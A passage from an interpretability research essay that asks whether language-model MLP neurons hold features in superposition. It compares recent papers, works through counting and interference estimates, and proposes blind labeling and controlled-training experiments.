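The result is strong evidence against neurons whose output vectors combine two or three equally prominent, unrelated concepts. It is weaker evidence against neurons shared by many more concepts. If a neuron served equally 100 features whose directions were perpendicular, its output vector would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each, so the vector might look like noise rather than two concepts. The test also wouldn't count a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since the two never occur at once.

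A neuron adds the same output vector at different strengths, but the vector's effect could in principle change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but steer toward an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so it is unclear how often a model's own neurons do.

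Hewitt's experiments also raise a problem for the definition of superposition, which assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction. If a direction's meaning depends on its strength and on what else is present, then we can't count features by counting directions.

### More facts than neurons

The number of facts a language model knows makes step 1 seem hard to deny but doesn't prove it, because a fact doesn't need its own neuron or feature. With 100 neurons for professions, 100 for nationalities and 100 for years of birth, a layer could distinguish a million kinds of people while every neuron had exactly one meaning.

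Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall fit this account. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the facts were distributed. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is the pattern composition would produce. Superposition would more likely involve neurons with no apparent connection to the fact.

Information theory also suggests that neurons are the wrong unit for counting facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP that stores $F$ facts with a number of parameters proportional to $F\log F$, the best possible rate. The method calculates the weights without training, and the MLP works inside a transformer. Earlier experiments showed that trained language models also store facts at close to the optimal rate.

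Suppose a model has to store a million facts, each linking a different name to one of a million possible answers. Each answer takes about 20 bits to specify, so all the facts take about 20 million bits. A neuron in Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. If each weight stored one bit, about 2,400 neurons could hold all the facts, or about 400 per neuron.

Whether this would be superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each fact, such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", is a feature, the neurons hold far more features than there are neurons. But one could say that the features are Ottawa, Canada and being a capital, and that the fact is a connection between them, stored in the weights. On that view, a model can know many more facts than it has neurons without having more features than neurons. Much of the disagreement over step 1 is about what to count as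 a feature, and a better estimate of how many facts a model knows wouldn't resolve it.

### Superposition in the residual stream instead

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that transformers compress features but says the compression happens in the residual stream. The claim applies to typical models that are well trained and close to full capacity, since superposition is unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity.

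Linsefors gives four reasons, one of which is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. In Pythia 6.9B, 524,288 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is 128 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the stream would have to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions.

Another is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. A rough calculation shows how quickly the problem could grow. Suppose 100 features with random directions are active in the stream at strength 1. Their combined interference with any other feature has a standard deviation of

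$$\sqrt{100/4096}\approx0.16.$$

If each neuron in a layer of 16,384 fires when the signal for its feature exceeds 0.5, about 11 will fire by mistake at each token. If shared neurons add an equal and independent amount of interference, the standard deviation of the total interference rises to 0.22, and about 190 neurons fire by mistake. A network could try to correct these errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably not be worthwhile.

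The last reason comes from VPD, a method for breaking a model's parameters into subcomponents, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026). Linsefors, a co-author, points out that VPD finds fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. This would count against superposition if VPD found everything the MLP does, but it could have missed rare functions or combined several into one subcomponent.

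Toy models give mixed support to the argument about interference. Features did share neurons in the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained. In a later example, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions, with a lower loss than expected from computing only 50. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this advantage to training labels that accidentally mixed the inputs together. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. Computing with shared neurons may therefore be harder than the later example suggested.

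Researchers who believe neurons are polysemantic agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, say that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through the stream's limited dimensions, which creates connections that are useless or harmful to the model.

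If every neuron had one meaning, a network's parts would be easier to understand, but its connections still wouldn't be readable from the weights. Neuron $i$ directly affects a later neuron $j$ through the product $w_j\cdot u_i$, where $u_i$ is neuron $i$'s output vector and $w_j$ is neuron $j$'s vector of input weights. Because there are so many neurons and so few dimensions, this product is rarely zero, even for unrelated neurons.

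### Meanings per neuron and neurons per concept

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Cammarata mainly studies what activates a neuron, Shone and Dunlap study what it outputs, and experiments on factual recall measure how many neurons a fact depends on. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but have one output, and a concept can depend on many neurons that each have a single meaning.

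A simple count connects two of these measures. Imagine a table with a row for each of a layer's $F$ features and a column for each of its $N$ neurons, with a mark wherever a feature activates a neuron. Let $r$ be the average number of neurons per feature and $c$ the average number of features per neuron. Counting the marks by row gives $Fr$, and counting them by column gives $Nc$, so

$$\frac{F}{N}=\frac{c}{r}.$$

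The layer has more features than neurons only if the average neuron has more meanings than the average feature has neurons.

Cammarata's estimates imply about 1.07 jobs for each pole that researchers understand, or up to 2.1 for a neuron with two active poles. If each job used one neuron, a layer of such neurons would have about twice as many jobs as neurons, which is superposition by the usual definition. If each job used three neurons, there would be about 0.7 jobs per neuron and no need for superposition. The 90% figure fits both cases, so deciding between them requires an estimate of how many neurons each job uses. Counting offshoots as separate features would raise $c$ and change the answer.

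A sparse probe uses only activations, so it can show what activates neurons but not what they output. For example, a probe for password crackers that used only the "John" neuron would make many mistakes on a dataset that included the Gospels, because the neuron activates on both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, even though its output is consistent.

At k = 1, the probe's precision gives partial information about $c$, because it falls when other things in the dataset also activate the neuron. The number of neurons at which accuracy levels off gives partial information about $r$, but often underestimates it because a probe can leave out duplicate neurons. Neither measurement gives $F$, which includes features that nobody has labeled.

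### Experiments that could decide more

The claim that most poles have a single function needs a blind test. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study of the 90% estimate. Raters could judge whether two inputs are related without knowing whether they activate the same neuron or different ones. Blinding matters because people readily find patterns even in random directions, as the BERT experiment showed. Repeating the ratings at several activation thresholds would show how much the estimate depends on weak activations.

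It would also help to know whether a neuron's offshoots are separate features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) points out that most studies of superposition assume that features are uncorrelated, so any interference between them is noise. But real concepts often occur together. Text about the Titanic usually involves boats, so if a neuron that detects the Titanic also slightly signals "boat", that signal will often be correct. A model might therefore put related features on the same neurons, and the result could look just like Cammarata's offshoots.

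A researcher could distinguish the two by finding other neurons that respond differently to "diy" and "do it yourself", and swapping their activations between the two phrases. If the model then continued the text as it would after the other phrase, it would be representing the phrases separately despite the shared neuron. If no such swap had any effect, the shared neuron would more likely represent a single, broader concept.

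The best way to test for a shortage of neurons would be to control the number of features. Researchers could train one-layer language models on text containing 20,000 invented word pairs, each with a meaning unrelated to its parts, and vary only the number of MLP neurons, from 2,000 to 40,000. If the superposition hypothesis is right, unrelated pairs will share neurons in the narrow models, which will still distinguish them. If Cammarata's account is right, the narrow models will group similar pairs or fail to learn the rarest ones. Because the researchers would know every pair and its frequency, they could also measure $r$ and $c$ directly.

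Tests on ordinary text may make neurons look simpler than they are. testingthewaters suggests trying neuron descriptions on random strings of words, tokens that cause strange behavior, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. If unrelated features share a neuron, these inputs are more likely than ordinary text to activate them at the same time.
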